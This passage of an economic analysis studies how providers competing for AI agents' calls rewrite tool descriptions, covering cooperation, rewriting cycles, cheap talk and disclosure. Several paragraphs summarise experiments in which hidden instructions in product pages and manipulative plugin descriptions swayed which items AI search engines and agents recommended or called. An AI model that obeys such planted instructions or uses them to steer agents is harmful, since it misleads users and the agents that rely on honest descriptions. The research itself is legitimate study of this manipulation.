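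The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to tools, because an answer can cite several pages while an agent often calls only one tool. But with tools, too, one competitor's rewriting changes the others' results. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, gives an example from the first experiments on GEO, in which adding citations raised the fifth-ranked source's visibility by 115.1%, while the first-ranked source's visibility fell by 30.3%.

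### Could providers agree to hold back?

Providers in a registry compete repeatedly, so they could in principle reward restraint and punish rewriting. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when that would succeed for two rivals who can manipulate an AI search engine. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they hold back until one manipulates and then both manipulate forever.

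Let R be the monthly payoff when everyone holds back, T the payoff of a provider that breaks the agreement alone, and Q the payoff when everyone manipulates. The discount factor δ measures patience: with δ = 0.99, a dollar next month is worth 99 cents today. Holding back is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − Q)

In the ten-provider example, a provider that rewrites first gains $426 of traffic in that month, minus the cost of rewriting. Afterwards everyone rewrites, so its traffic returns to $100 and its only punishment is paying for its own rewriting every month.

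If rewriting costs $10 a month and δ is 0.99, the future punishment costs a provider $990 in today's money. That outweighs the net gain of $416 from breaking the agreement, so the agreement holds. If AI cuts the cost of rewriting to $1, the punishment falls to $99 against a gain of $425, and the agreement fails. It would hold only if δ were at least 0.998. Hu proves more generally that cheaper manipulation makes cooperation harder. For tool providers, cheap AI writing therefore reduces what they lose in the trap but makes it harder to escape.

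Hu also considers a cost that manipulators pay only once, which may describe a tool listing better. A one-time cost makes cooperation even harder. In the ten-provider example, cooperation becomes impossible because a provider that has paid for its rewrite gets the same $100 a month during the punishment as it did while cooperating.

The threat is stronger if widespread manipulation drives traffic away. Hu writes β for the fraction of the market's value that survives when both manipulations succeed, p for the chance that a manipulation succeeds, and c for its cost as a fraction of the market. The required patience is then

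δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

With p = 0.8 and c = 0.001, the threshold is 0.998 if the market keeps its full value and 0.71 if it loses half. Providers are therefore more likely to hold back when joint manipulation would ruin the market for all of them.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes experiments in which two AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, were asked to recommend one of four competing products, while the number of product pages that tried to manipulate the answer varied. An honest owner gained by joining in, however many pages were already doing so. Yet when all four did it, each product was recommended less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages contained manipulations.

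Nestaas and colleagues ran a similar test with news plugins, an early form of tool. With GPT-4 Turbo, each provider again had a reason to manipulate, but together they were selected less often as a result. With Claude 3 Opus, a single manipulative plugin could win calls, but when several tried, the model called a neutral news plugin or none at all, so the gain from manipulating disappeared.

These tests used 2024 models, and many of the manipulations were hidden instructions, which a model may treat as an attack. Ordinary praise is less likely to make an agent refuse to choose. Favourable wording alone didn't sway the plugin choices in these tests, but it did sway the newer models that Wang tested. If agents keep calling some tool however the descriptions are worded, β stays close to 1 and providers lose little when they all praise their tools.

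### Would an agreement last in an open registry?

Hu's model has two players, and each sees at the end of every round whether the other has manipulated. An open registry has many more players. In Microsoft's survey of 1,470 servers, 32 had a tool named "search". Each extra rival is another provider that could break an agreement to abstain, and the reward for breaking it grows with the number of rivals. If an equal share is worth $100 and κ is 10, the first provider to rewrite its description gains $82 with one rival, $426 with nine and $817 with ninety-nine.

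Hu's extension to many players seems to point the other way, because in it cooperation gets easier as more players attack at once and have to split the gain. But this does little to deter a single provider from rewriting its description while everyone else abstains, since that provider keeps the whole gain.

Providers also differ in patience and in costs, and Hu shows that cooperation survives only if the provider most tempted to break it still chooses to cooperate. A company that has invested in its reputation may care about next year's traffic. A newcomer with no traffic to lose, or a developer who plans to shut a server down in a few months, has much less reason to, and one such provider is enough to start the rewriting.

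Of the conditions for cooperation, a registry comes closest to meeting the one that rivals can see each other's actions. Anyone can read a rival's tool description and compare it with last month's, whereas website owners often have to infer what their rivals have done from rankings and traffic. Deciding what counts as a breach is more difficult, because a new sentence may be praise or may describe a new function. About half of the multi-version servers in the official MCP registry had changed what they advertised. Hu treats perfect visibility as the best case and expects cooperation to be harder when rivals have to work from unclear signals.

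A provider also can't punish one offender without harming the rivals that kept to the agreement. It can retaliate only by rewriting its own description, which takes calls from every rival.

The market built by Tang and colleagues does not test whether sellers with long memories could do better. Its ten seller agents could see every current description and how often agents had chosen each tool in the previous round, so rewriting was fairly visible. But each round began in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so a seller could not remember who had rewritten first and could not follow a grim trigger. The constant rewriting therefore shows what sellers do when they consider one round at a time. Sellers with longer memories might show more restraint, but the theory gives little reason to expect it when there are many rivals and rewriting is almost free. The registry can offer another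 way out. In Wang's model, providers stop paying for praise if the registry puts every description into the same neutral form and randomises the order of the list.

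## Does the rewriting ever settle down?

In Wang's game each provider has only two options, so the rewriting soon ends, once every provider has added praise. Real providers can choose among countless wordings and answer each other's edits for years. Whether they ever stop depends largely on how sharply agents respond to small differences between descriptions and on what it costs a provider to maintain an attractive description.

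Game theorists study such questions by letting players move one at a time. In better-response dynamics, a player switches to any strategy that earns it more than its current one, given what the others are doing. In best-response dynamics, it switches to a strategy that earns it the most. The process converges if it reaches a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player picks its strategy at random. Better-response dynamics assume very little, since a provider that tries out edits and keeps the ones that win more calls is already following them.

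### Two providers that never stop

Suppose providers A and B compete for traffic worth $100 a month, and each can use a plain description, a moderate rewrite or a heavy one. The moderate rewrite costs $35 a month to maintain and the heavy one $70. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the agent sends every call to the tool with the more heavily rewritten description, or splits the calls evenly if both are rewritten equally heavily. The table shows A's monthly profit, and B's is symmetric.

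| | B plain | B moderate | B heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plain** | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| **A moderate** | $65 | $15 | −$35 |
| **A heavy** | $30 | $30 | −$20 |

Both descriptions start out plain. A makes a moderate rewrite and earns $65. B now gets no calls and does best with a heavy rewrite, which earns it $30. A is losing $35 a month and can't win the calls back at a profit, so it returns to its plain description. B no longer needs a heavy rewrite to win, so it cuts back to a moderate one. A then overtakes B with a heavy rewrite, B returns to its plain description, A cuts back to a moderate rewrite, and the cycle starts again.

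No pair of descriptions in the table is stable, but the game has a mixed equilibrium in which each provider randomly picks a plain description 30% of the time, a moderate one 40% of the time and a heavy one 30% of the time. The descriptions would therefore change constantly. Each provider would earn an average of $15 a month, compared with $50 if both stayed plain.

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, found the same pattern when they simulated two web publishers competing to rank first in a search engine. The publishers took turns moving their texts slightly closer to the user's question, until one gave up and went back towards its original text. The winner then retreated too, staying just close enough to keep the lead, and the loser started competing again. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, prove that such cycles can also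 arise among platforms that choose which AI model to offer, if users always go to the platform that serves them best.

Under winner-takes-all, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one, so overtaking always looks attractive. The cycle can end if the agent instead selects tools in proportion to their weights, as in Wang's rule. If each step up in the example multiplies a description's weight by 4, neither provider gains by leaving its plain description. But if each step multiplies the weight by 10, the best responses are the same as under winner-takes-all and the cycle returns.

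### Games that have to come to rest

For some games there is a proof that the moves must end. A game is a potential game if a single function Φ of everyone's strategies tracks all the players' incentives at once. Whenever one player switches from strategy x to x′ while the others stay put, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's payoff:

Φ(x′, others) − Φ(x, others) = u(x′, others) − u(x, others)

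In the first example with A and B, a rewrite raised a provider's profit by $20 whether or not its rival had rewritten. So $20 times the number of rewritten descriptions is a potential. It starts at $0, rises to $20 after one provider rewrites, and reaches its maximum of $40 after both do.

In general, suppose players switch only if they gain more than some small amount ε. Each switch then raises Φ by more than ε. If Φ has a highest and a lowest value, the players can make only a limited number of switches, in any order, before nobody can gain more than ε. The three-description game can't have a potential, because the six moves of its cycle raise the movers' profits by $200 in total, so Φ would have to rise by $200 while returning to its starting value.

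Wang's game is a potential game for any number of identical providers, because the gain from rewriting depends only on how many others have rewritten. This is much harder to guarantee when providers have more wordings to choose from. Madmon and colleagues prove that the only proportional rule that yields a potential game in every contest of their type is the one that gives everyone an equal share regardless of what they write.

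### Publishers that chase a moving answer

The fullest recent treatment concerns AI search engines, which write an answer from several publishers' texts and credit some of them as sources. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, represent each text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Publisher i starts with an original text xᵢ⁰ and can move to any other point xᵢ. Its payoff is

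uᵢ = rᵢ − λ d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

Here rᵢ is the publisher's share of the credit, and d is the squared distance between two points, scaled to at most 1. Moving away from the original text lowers the publisher's payoff because the text no longer conveys what the publisher meant, and λ sets how much the payoff falls.

The answer is also a point, which the search engine computes by averaging the k texts closest to the user's question and mixing the result with its own knowledge. It then credits publishers according to how close their texts are to that answer. Each publisher is therefore trying to get close to an answer that its own edits and its rivals' edits can move.

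Dekel and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the credit among n publishers.

| Rule | Publisher's share of the credit | What the proofs show |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | Everything goes to the text closest to the answer | Some games have no pure equilibrium |
| Softmax | In proportion to e^(−β × distance to the answer) | Moves can cycle when β is high |
| Linear | 1/n, plus m times the gap between rivals' average distance and the publisher's own | Always converges if the answer uses every text, but can cycle otherwise |

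β sets how steeply softmax favours closer texts, and m, which can be at most 1/n, does the same for the linear rule.

One of their examples shows that the rewriting may never settle down under the winner-takes-all rule. Three publishers start with the same original text, at 0.5 on a line, and have since moved to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The answer is the average of their positions, 0.7, so the second publisher gets all the credit. The first then moves to 0.8, midway between the other two, which makes the average 0.8 and wins it the credit. The second moves to 0.85, midway between its rivals, and wins the credit back. The third can do the same, and so on forever, with all the credit going to whichever publisher moved last, even as the three texts become more and more alike.

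Under the linear rule, a publisher's gain from a move doesn't jump in this way, and if the answer uses all n texts, the game has a potential. The proof fails when the answer uses only the k closest texts. An exact potential requires any two publishers to affect each other equally, but only the edits of publishers inside that group change the answer. Dekel and colleagues construct a game of this kind in which three publishers cycle through the same eight positions indefinitely.

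Because the proofs only establish what is possible, Dekel and colleagues also ran simulations to see what usually happens. They ran 500 for each setting, with five publishers moving points in a two-dimensional space for up to 1,000 rounds. Winner-takes-all almost never converged. Softmax and the linear rule always converged when the answer used all five texts, and converged less often the fewer it used. Softmax converged sooner than the linear rule, even though softmax is not guaranteed to converge.

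The softmax in the main simulations was very gentle, though. With β = 1, a text right at the answer gets at most e (about 2.7) times the credit of the most distant text possible. A steeper version with β = 2 also converged every time, but its ratio is still at most 7.4. Wang's estimates of κ for stacked praise on the main tasks were higher than that, so Dekel and colleagues did not simulate agents that respond so strongly to praise alone.

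Madmon and colleagues provide better evidence for steep rules. They ran simulations with β as high as 10, where one text's weight could be about 22,000 times another's, and every run converged. Those runs had only two publishers and a fixed question as the target. They also found a pair of publishers whose rewriting can cycle at β = 5, so a steep softmax is usually stable in this model but not always.

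### Does stability serve users?

A market that settles down is easier to predict, and its providers waste less on edits, but its users may still be worse off. To assess user welfare, Dekel and colleagues measured how close the answer is to the user's question and how close the credited texts are to the answer. For publishers, they added up the payoffs, which equal the total credit minus the total penalty for drifting.

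When the answer used all the texts, publishers did worst under winner-takes-all, because they had to rewrite more drastically to get any credit. Users generally did better under it than under softmax or the linear rule, on both measures. But when the search engine relied entirely on publishers' texts, winner-takes-all produced less relevant answers than the stable rules did.

The best overall rule therefore depends on whose interests are given more weight. In the simulations, winner-takes-all did best when publishers' payoffs had little weight, softmax when they had a lot, and the linear rule when the weights were more even.

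Madmon and colleagues reached a different conclusion about users from a very similar model. Under winner-takes-all, each time the publishers competed to overtake each other, the leading text came almost as close as possible to the user's question, but relevance fell sharply when both then retreated. Averaged over time, users did better under softmax with β at 5 or 10, which kept the texts close to the question permanently.

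The steepness of softmax helps reconcile the two results. A gentle softmax sends users to poor texts fairly often and gives publishers little reason to improve, so winner-takes-all can serve users better despite the cycles. A steep softmax sends most users to the best text without letting a tiny lead capture all of them. The conflict between stability and user welfare in the newer simulations may therefore come partly from the narrow range of β, though the moving target could matter too.

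### When one text has to suit several kinds of request

The models above deal with one question at a time, but a tool description has to attract many kinds of request with the same few sentences. Older research shows that this creates further problems.

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, which ranks texts by how likely they are to be relevant. This order is optimal for a fixed set of texts. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) prove in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that it can stop being optimal once authors adapt their texts to the ranking, and that adding some randomness can leave users better off.

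An example in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) helps explain why. Provider A can offer one of two items, and provider B has only one. The table shows how satisfied three users would be with each item.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's second item | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
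| B's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the system always shows each user the better match, A wins two users with its first item and only one with its second. So it offers the first, and the users' satisfaction adds up to 2.0, compared with 2.6 if it had offered the second. A wins user 3 with a score of 0.2 against 0.1, and the rule rewards that just as much as winning with 0.9.

If the system instead picks items at random, with probability proportional to satisfaction, A can expect to win about 1.3 users with its first item and 1.8 with its second, so it offers the second. Total satisfaction then averages about 2.4. Users sometimes get the worse match, but the items on offer are better.

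But randomness doesn't always make the market settle down. Suppose two email tools can both handle mailing lists, attachments and scheduled sending, but a description has room to feature only two of these, one more prominently than the other. Each provider chooses among three descriptions, which it can write at no cost.

| Description | Features first | Features second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduling | Attachments |
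| 2 | Mailing lists | Scheduling |
| 3 | Attachments | Mailing lists |

If the agent picks the description that features its request more prominently, description 1 beats description 2 on two of the three kinds of request. Description 2 beats 3 in the same way, and 3 beats 1. As in rock-paper-scissors, every option loses to another, so at least one provider can always do better by switching.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz study a game with this structure, in which a system they call a mediator chooses what to show. They set four modest fairness conditions: the mediator must never show a useless item, must treat equally good items equally, must consider each user separately, and must show the best item more often than any other. They prove that no mediator that always shows something can meet all four conditions and guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game. This result covers both winner-takes-all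 and proportional rules.

Their solution is a mediator that sometimes shows nothing. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, discards every item whose satisfaction score is below that number, and picks at random among the rest. If the best item scores 0.9, the user gets nothing 10% of the time. This makes every such contest a potential game, so the providers' moves always converge. But if users get no value from seeing nothing, their best possible satisfaction can exceed what they actually get by an unlimited factor. The same is true if the mediator always shows the best match.

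An agent could copy this rule by sometimes calling no tool, which might be tolerable when the tool is optional. But for someone who needs a newsletter sent, a 10% chance of a deliberate refusal is a serious drawback, even if it keeps descriptions stable. The mediator also needs to know how satisfied each user would be, while an agent can judge only from the descriptions.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies authors who choose a topic to write about and whose quality on each topic is fixed. If the search engine uses a winner-takes-all rule, always showing the best text on a topic, every sequence of improving moves ends in an equilibrium. Softmax and similar rules can produce cycles. Authors can't overtake a rival by rewriting, because the ranking depends on their fixed quality. Winner-takes-all may therefore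 be far less of a problem when agents judge tools by their real performance than when they judge them by their descriptions.

### Copying the winner

Providers in these models know how the system chooses, but real providers often have to guess. An obvious approach is to imitate whoever is winning. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) analysed this situation with a model and with ranking competitions among students. The students gradually made their documents more like the winners of earlier rounds, and the model showed why this makes sense for someone who can see the rankings but not the rule behind them. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) reports the same pattern on the web, where pages that rose to the top for a query had become more similar to that query's earlier winners.

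Researchers have observed copying in competitions between humans, between humans and AI authors, and among AI authors alone, according to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025). In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which language models given a few examples promoted a document about as well as human publishers did in a single round. They trained their own models on feedback from the ranking system, and these outperformed the models that had only seen examples.

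Tool providers can easily copy their rivals' descriptions because registries display them. Copying makes descriptions more alike, but it doesn't necessarily end the rewriting, because a leader whose rivals have caught up has a reason to try something new. Copying a tool's description doesn't change the tool itself, whereas copying a web page reproduces much of what made the page useful to readers.

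### From publishers to tools

A provider's overall share of requests changes more smoothly than the outcome of any single request. Each request is often winner-takes-all, because the agent calls only one tool, but a provider earns its income from many requests, which users word differently and different models handle. A slightly better description wins a few more of them. The share can still change steeply, as Wang's results for stacked praise show.

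Shortlists bring back the sudden jumps in a provider's share of calls. If six email tools are equally suitable and the search program passes five to the agent, the provider in sixth place gets no calls, and a tiny edit could raise its share from zero to 20%. The models of AI search don't capture this well, since in them a publisher can still receive credit when its text is left out of the answer. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, with a model of a platform that shows each user the K most relevant items while creators keep adjusting what they make. Users do reasonably well in the long run if they choose with some randomness and see a reasonable number of alternatives. A longer shortlist may help agents for the same reason, though it would give them more text to read.

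The linear rule, the only one of the three with a guarantee, is hardly practical for choosing tools because no tool's share of calls can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of tools. If one of ten tools were a perfect match and the other nine were useless, the perfect match would get 20% of the calls and the useless tools would get the other 80%.

The biggest difference between tools and the publishers in these models is the cost of rewriting. The cycle between A and B depended on the heavy rewrite costing $70, more than the $50 that an equal share of the traffic was worth, so neither provider could afford to keep it once the other had it too. Madmon and colleagues' proof that two publishers may have no equilibrium similarly requires that moving a text all the way to the user's question cost more than half the prize. Rewriting a tool description probably costs far less. If the moderate rewrite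 costs $1 a month and the heavy one $2, both providers end up with heavy rewrites and earn $48 each. Even under winner-takes-all, neither goes back to a plain description, because that would save $2 but lose every call.

Tool providers also gain less than publishers by going back to their original text. A publisher that does so recovers what it meant to write, but a provider has already paid for the rewrite and gains nothing by withdrawing it, unless the inflated description was attracting requests that the tool served badly.

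Providers should therefore settle on about as much praise as the character limit and the agents' selection behaviour allow. Their choice of which functions to feature is less likely to settle. The rock-paper-scissors example holds even when rewriting is free, because a short description can't give every function the most prominent place. A change in the agents can also restart the contest, since the wording that makes a tool more likely to be chosen differs between models.

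The welfare results apply least well to tools. In the publisher models, the text is the product, so a text closer to the question serves the user better by definition. Winner-takes-all helped users in the simulations because it moved texts closer to the question. With tools, it moves only the descriptions closer to requests, so users may be no better off.

The constant rewriting in the market built by Tang and colleagues doesn't by itself show that the sellers were caught in a cycle. All ten sellers moved at once, whereas the convergence proofs assume that players take turns. Rewriting also cost nothing, so a seller could keep changing its wording even if it gained nothing. Descriptions can keep changing after the market has settled in every way that matters to users, so it is better to track the claims they make and the tools agents call than the number of edits.

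## What can an agent still learn from descriptions when claims are free?

Descriptions help an agent choose only if good and bad tools are described differently. But a bad tool's provider gets more calls by describing it like a good one. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it. Cheap talk can still carry information, but how much depends on how closely the sender's interests match the receiver's.

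### A seller that wants to look slightly better

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model, which might apply to tools as follows. A tool can handle a share t of requests, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and only its provider knows t. The agent wants to estimate t correctly. The provider wants the estimate to be t + b, where b is its bias, because it wants the tool to look somewhat better than it is, but not so good that the tool attracts many requests it will fail.

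The provider can't credibly report t itself, because an agent that believed the report would give it a reason to add b. It can credibly report a range, though. Suppose there are two ranges, below s and above s. The agent's best estimates are their midpoints, s/2 and (1 + s)/2. A provider whose tool is exactly at s must find the two reports equally attractive, so its preferred estimate has to lie halfway between them:

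s + b = ½ [s/2 + (1 + s)/2], which gives s = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.12, the split is at 0.26, and the agent estimates either 0.13 or 0.63. A smaller bias allows finer reports. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, calculates that reports can distinguish up to four ranges at a bias of 0.04 and seven at 0.01. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the split falls to zero and the provider can't credibly report anything.

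### A seller that always wants the call

A provider that earns money per call usually wants the call whatever its tool can do. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses senders like this, whose preferences don't depend on the truth. If one message gave such a sender a higher payoff than another, it would never send the other. So in equilibrium, all the messages it uses must give it the same payoff.

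When claims are free, an agent deciding whether to call a single tool learns nothing from its description. Suppose 20% of email tools can handle attachments, and claiming to do so wins calls. Every provider then makes the claim, so 20% of the tools that make it can handle attachments, which the agent already knew. Economists call this outcome babbling. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, babbling is always one possible equilibrium of cheap talk, and it is the only kind when the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always prefers the same one.

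Descriptions can still convey some information when the agent has more options. Lipnowski and Ravid's example is a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, but the same numbers work for a provider with two tools. The provider earns $1 per call from a basic tool and $2 from a premium one. Each request suits exactly one of the tools, with either equally likely, and the agent calls a tool only if it is at least 75% sure that the tool fits.

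If the agent always followed the provider's advice, the provider would always recommend the premium tool. Suppose instead that the provider recommends the premium tool whenever it is the right one, and also a third of the time when the basic tool is right. A basic recommendation is then always correct, but a premium one is correct only 75% of the time. At that rate the agent is indifferent between following a premium recommendation and ignoring it, and it follows them half the time. The provider now earns $1 on average from either recommendation, so it has no reason to change its behaviour, which makes its advice credible.

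A seller can also compare its own goods credibly. Lipnowski and Ravid show that a seller who wants a sale, but doesn't care which product it sells, can tell a buyer which product is best. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, found more generally that an openly biased expert can make credible comparisons across several dimensions. A provider could likewise tell an agent whether its tool is better at scheduling or at attachments, provided both claims bring in the same number of calls. If scheduling brought in more, every provider would claim scheduling as its strength. Even an honest comparison doesn't tell the agent whether a rival's tool is better at both.

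### What uninformative descriptions cost users

A hypothetical registry has ten tools for the same job. Two each fulfil 90% of the requests they receive, and the other eight each fulfil 10%. If a fraction g of calls goes to the two good tools, the task success rate is 10% + 80% × g. The table uses the proportional selection rule for the two intermediate cases.

| Descriptions and how the agent reads them | Calls to good tools | Task success |
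|---|---|---|
| Descriptions identify the good tools | 100% | 90% |
| Good tools' descriptions have four times the weight | 50% | 50% |
| All descriptions look alike | 20% | 26% |
| Weak tools' descriptions have four times the weight | 6% | 15% |
| Only weak tools make the boldest claims, and the agent always believes the boldest | 0% | 10% |

A rational agent's success rate can't fall below 26%, because it could always ignore the descriptions and pick at random. Only a credulous agent can do worse. Providers of weak tools may well boast more than providers of good ones, since a capable tool leaves less room for exaggeration. If the agent knew that weak tools had the most boastful descriptions, it would avoid those tools and get back to 90%.

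The 26% case resembles the market in George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average and then the price. In the tool registry, each good tool gets 10% of the calls, the same as each bad one, so its provider earns nothing extra for quality, and earns less than the others if good tools cost more to run. Tang and colleagues describe one group of their markets as having reached this state.

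### Why sellers exaggerate even when buyers know it

In pure cheap talk, words mean whatever the receiver takes them to mean, so senders have no particular reason to inflate their claims. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, explains inflation by assuming that lying makes the sender worse off, for example through penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. A false sentence about a tool takes no more work to write than a true one, so for tool providers the disincentive would have to come from refunds, complaints, removal from the registry, or the writer's scruples.

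Suppose tools return data fields, such as a product's price or rating, and each extra field that agents believe in is worth b = $20 a month to the provider. Overstating by e fields costs (k/2)e², with k = $10, so each further exaggeration costs more than the one before. If agents take claims at face value, the provider's gain is

be − (k/2)e²

This is highest when e = b/k, or two fields. A tool with six fields claims eight.

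Agents could learn to subtract two from every claim, but providers would still exaggerate. Claiming one more field would still raise the agent's estimate by one, so the provider's best choice would stay the same, and a provider that honestly claimed six would appear to have four. Each provider therefore pays $20 a month to exaggerate, even though no agent is misled. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) finds a similar result in a model with a fully rational receiver. In that model, the sender wants the receiver to overestimate the true value by b, and lying reduces the sender's payoff by k times the squared overstatement. The overstatement approaches b/k as the true value rises.

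If all tools exaggerate by the same known amount, agents can correct for it, but this works only while tools have room to exaggerate. Suppose a tool can have at most twelve fields, with equal numbers of tools at each level from one to twelve. Tools with ten, eleven or twelve fields all claim twelve. A tool with nine would normally claim eleven, and agents would correctly put it at nine. If it claims twelve, agents put it at 10.5, the average for all tools making that claim. The higher estimate is worth $30 more to the tool and the bigger lie costs it $25 more, so it claims twelve. A tool with eight fields would gain $50 by claiming twelve but pay another $60, so it does not. Agents can still rank the tools with up to eight fields, but they cannot distinguish between tools in the top third of the market.

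Kartik proves that when claims have a ceiling, some bunching at the top is unavoidable, however costly lies are. The bunch grows as lies get cheaper. If k falls to $1 in the example, every tool claims all twelve fields, so the descriptions no longer distinguish the tools.

Credulous buyers make exaggeration worse. Kartik and colleagues consider a seller that wants a mixed audience's average estimate to exceed the truth by b. If a fraction α of the audience takes claims at face value and the rest discount them correctly, the seller overstates by b/α, or 4b when a quarter of the audience is credulous. The sophisticated buyers lose nothing, but each credulous buyer is misled more when fewer buyers are credulous.

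The seller in that model stops at b/α because it doesn't want buyers to overrate it too much. A provider that always wants more calls has no such reason to stop. Kartik notes that when the conflict of interest is large enough, the highest claim works best on credulous receivers, whatever the truth.

### Sellers with different scruples

Discounting also fails when sellers exaggerate by different amounts. Suppose one tool returns nine fields and its provider claims ten, while another returns seven and its provider claims twelve. An agent that subtracts the same number from both claims still picks the worse tool. This could easily happen in a registry where different AI models write the descriptions, since the models in Tang and colleagues' market differed greatly in how much they exaggerated. An agent that knew which model wrote each description could adjust its discount, but descriptions don't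 normally come with that information.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general. Each agent in the model has a natural action, which it would take if nobody were judging it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can exceed that action. An observer sees only the action the agent actually takes. As the rewards for a high action increase, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

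In a second paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight the observer should put on such results. Let η be the claim a provider would make if claims didn't affect its calls, and γ its gaming ability. If the agent raises its estimate by w for each extra unit that a provider claims, the provider claims

x = η + mwγ

where m measures how easy it is to manipulate claims. The more the agent relies on claims, the more they reflect γ.

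To see the effect, let η and γ be unrelated, measure both from their averages, and let m² times the variance of γ be 7/8 of the variance of η. The agent's average squared error, as a fraction of the variance of η, is then

(1 − w)² + (7/8)w⁴

An agent that takes claims at face value (w = 1) has an error of 0.88, only slightly below the error of 1 it would have if it ignored them. If it keeps adjusting w to fit the claims it sees, it settles at w = 0.7, with an error of 0.30. A weight of 0.6 lowers the error to 0.27. At that weight, the agent relies on the claims less than their accuracy seems to justify, which gives providers less reason to game them and so keeps them more accurate.

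A single user's agent can't achieve this, because providers respond to how agents choose in general. A model developer might be able to if its model makes a large share of the choices.

Muddling isn't always harmful. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthy students preparing more. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted university performance better. Descriptions might likewise become more informative if the providers that polish them most also maintain their tools best. Cheap AI writing probably weakens that link, because a provider that neglects its tool can have an equally polished description.

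### When sellers can prove what they claim

One classical solution to cheap talk is disclosure that the buyer can verify. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, argue that when sellers can stay silent but can't lie, competition for favourable estimates of quality drives nearly all of them to disclose.

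In the market with one to twelve fields, suppose each provider can prove its number for free. If all of them stay silent, agents estimate 6.5 fields for every tool, so providers with seven or more gain by proving it. Agents then lower their estimate for the silent tools to 3.5, and providers with four to six fields disclose. The estimate falls to 2, so providers with three fields disclose, and then to 1.5, so those with two disclose as well. Only a provider with one field has nothing to gain, so agents can infer that a silent tool has one field. Economists call this process unravelling.

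Unravelling works only if proof is easy to provide, every provider has it, and agents know that and treat silence as bad news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. Suppose half the providers at every level have no test records. Agents then estimate about 5.5 fields for a tool whose provider stays silent. Providers that can prove six or more fields do so, but those that can prove only five or fewer stay silent, and agents can't tell them apart from providers without records. A twelve-field tool whose provider never tested it gets the same low estimate.

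Kartik extends his model to let senders be vague or silent without penalty. When senders and receivers have strongly opposed interests, the outcome moves from babbling (no information) to unravelling (full disclosure) as the penalty for lying rises from zero to a prohibitive level. The market may therefore not need perfect proof of every claim, since a moderate expected penalty for false claims would let agents tell some tools apart.

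### Signals that cost bad sellers more

A seller can also reveal its quality by doing something that would be too expensive for a worse seller. Michael Spence introduced this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where capable workers acquire education that is more costly for less capable workers. A signal can fully separate good sellers from bad ones only if strengthening it costs better sellers less. Praise in a tool description can't separate them, because having an AI write it costs the same for a bad tool as for a good one.

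A guarantee could help an agent tell good tools from weak ones. Suppose that in the registry with two good tools, providers earn $0.50 per call, and some promise to pay $1 for every failed call. A good tool fails 10% of the time, so its provider still earns $0.40 per call on average. A weak tool fails 90% of the time, so its provider would lose $0.40 per call. Only providers of good tools can afford the promise, as long as somebody can establish that a call failed and the provider can't disappear without paying.

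Phillip Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) suggested that expensive advertising can signal quality even if it contains no facts. Satisfied customers come back, so a new customer is worth more to the maker of a good product. If a satisfied user brings in $10 and a disappointed one $0.50, the provider of a good tool can spend $5 to attract each new user and still make a profit, while the provider of a weak tool would lose money. Milgrom and John Roberts formalized the idea in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986), where firms can signal quality through both prices and advertising.

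Nelson's argument depends on repeat business. If agents keep no record of past failures, advertising a bad tool can be as profitable as advertising a good one.

Even successful signals are expensive. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate how much of the benefit sellers burn to set themselves apart. In the textbook case, being recognised as having quality θ is worth θ, and a signal of size a costs a/θ. If A(θ) is the equilibrium signal, the extra cost of looking slightly better must equal the extra benefit:

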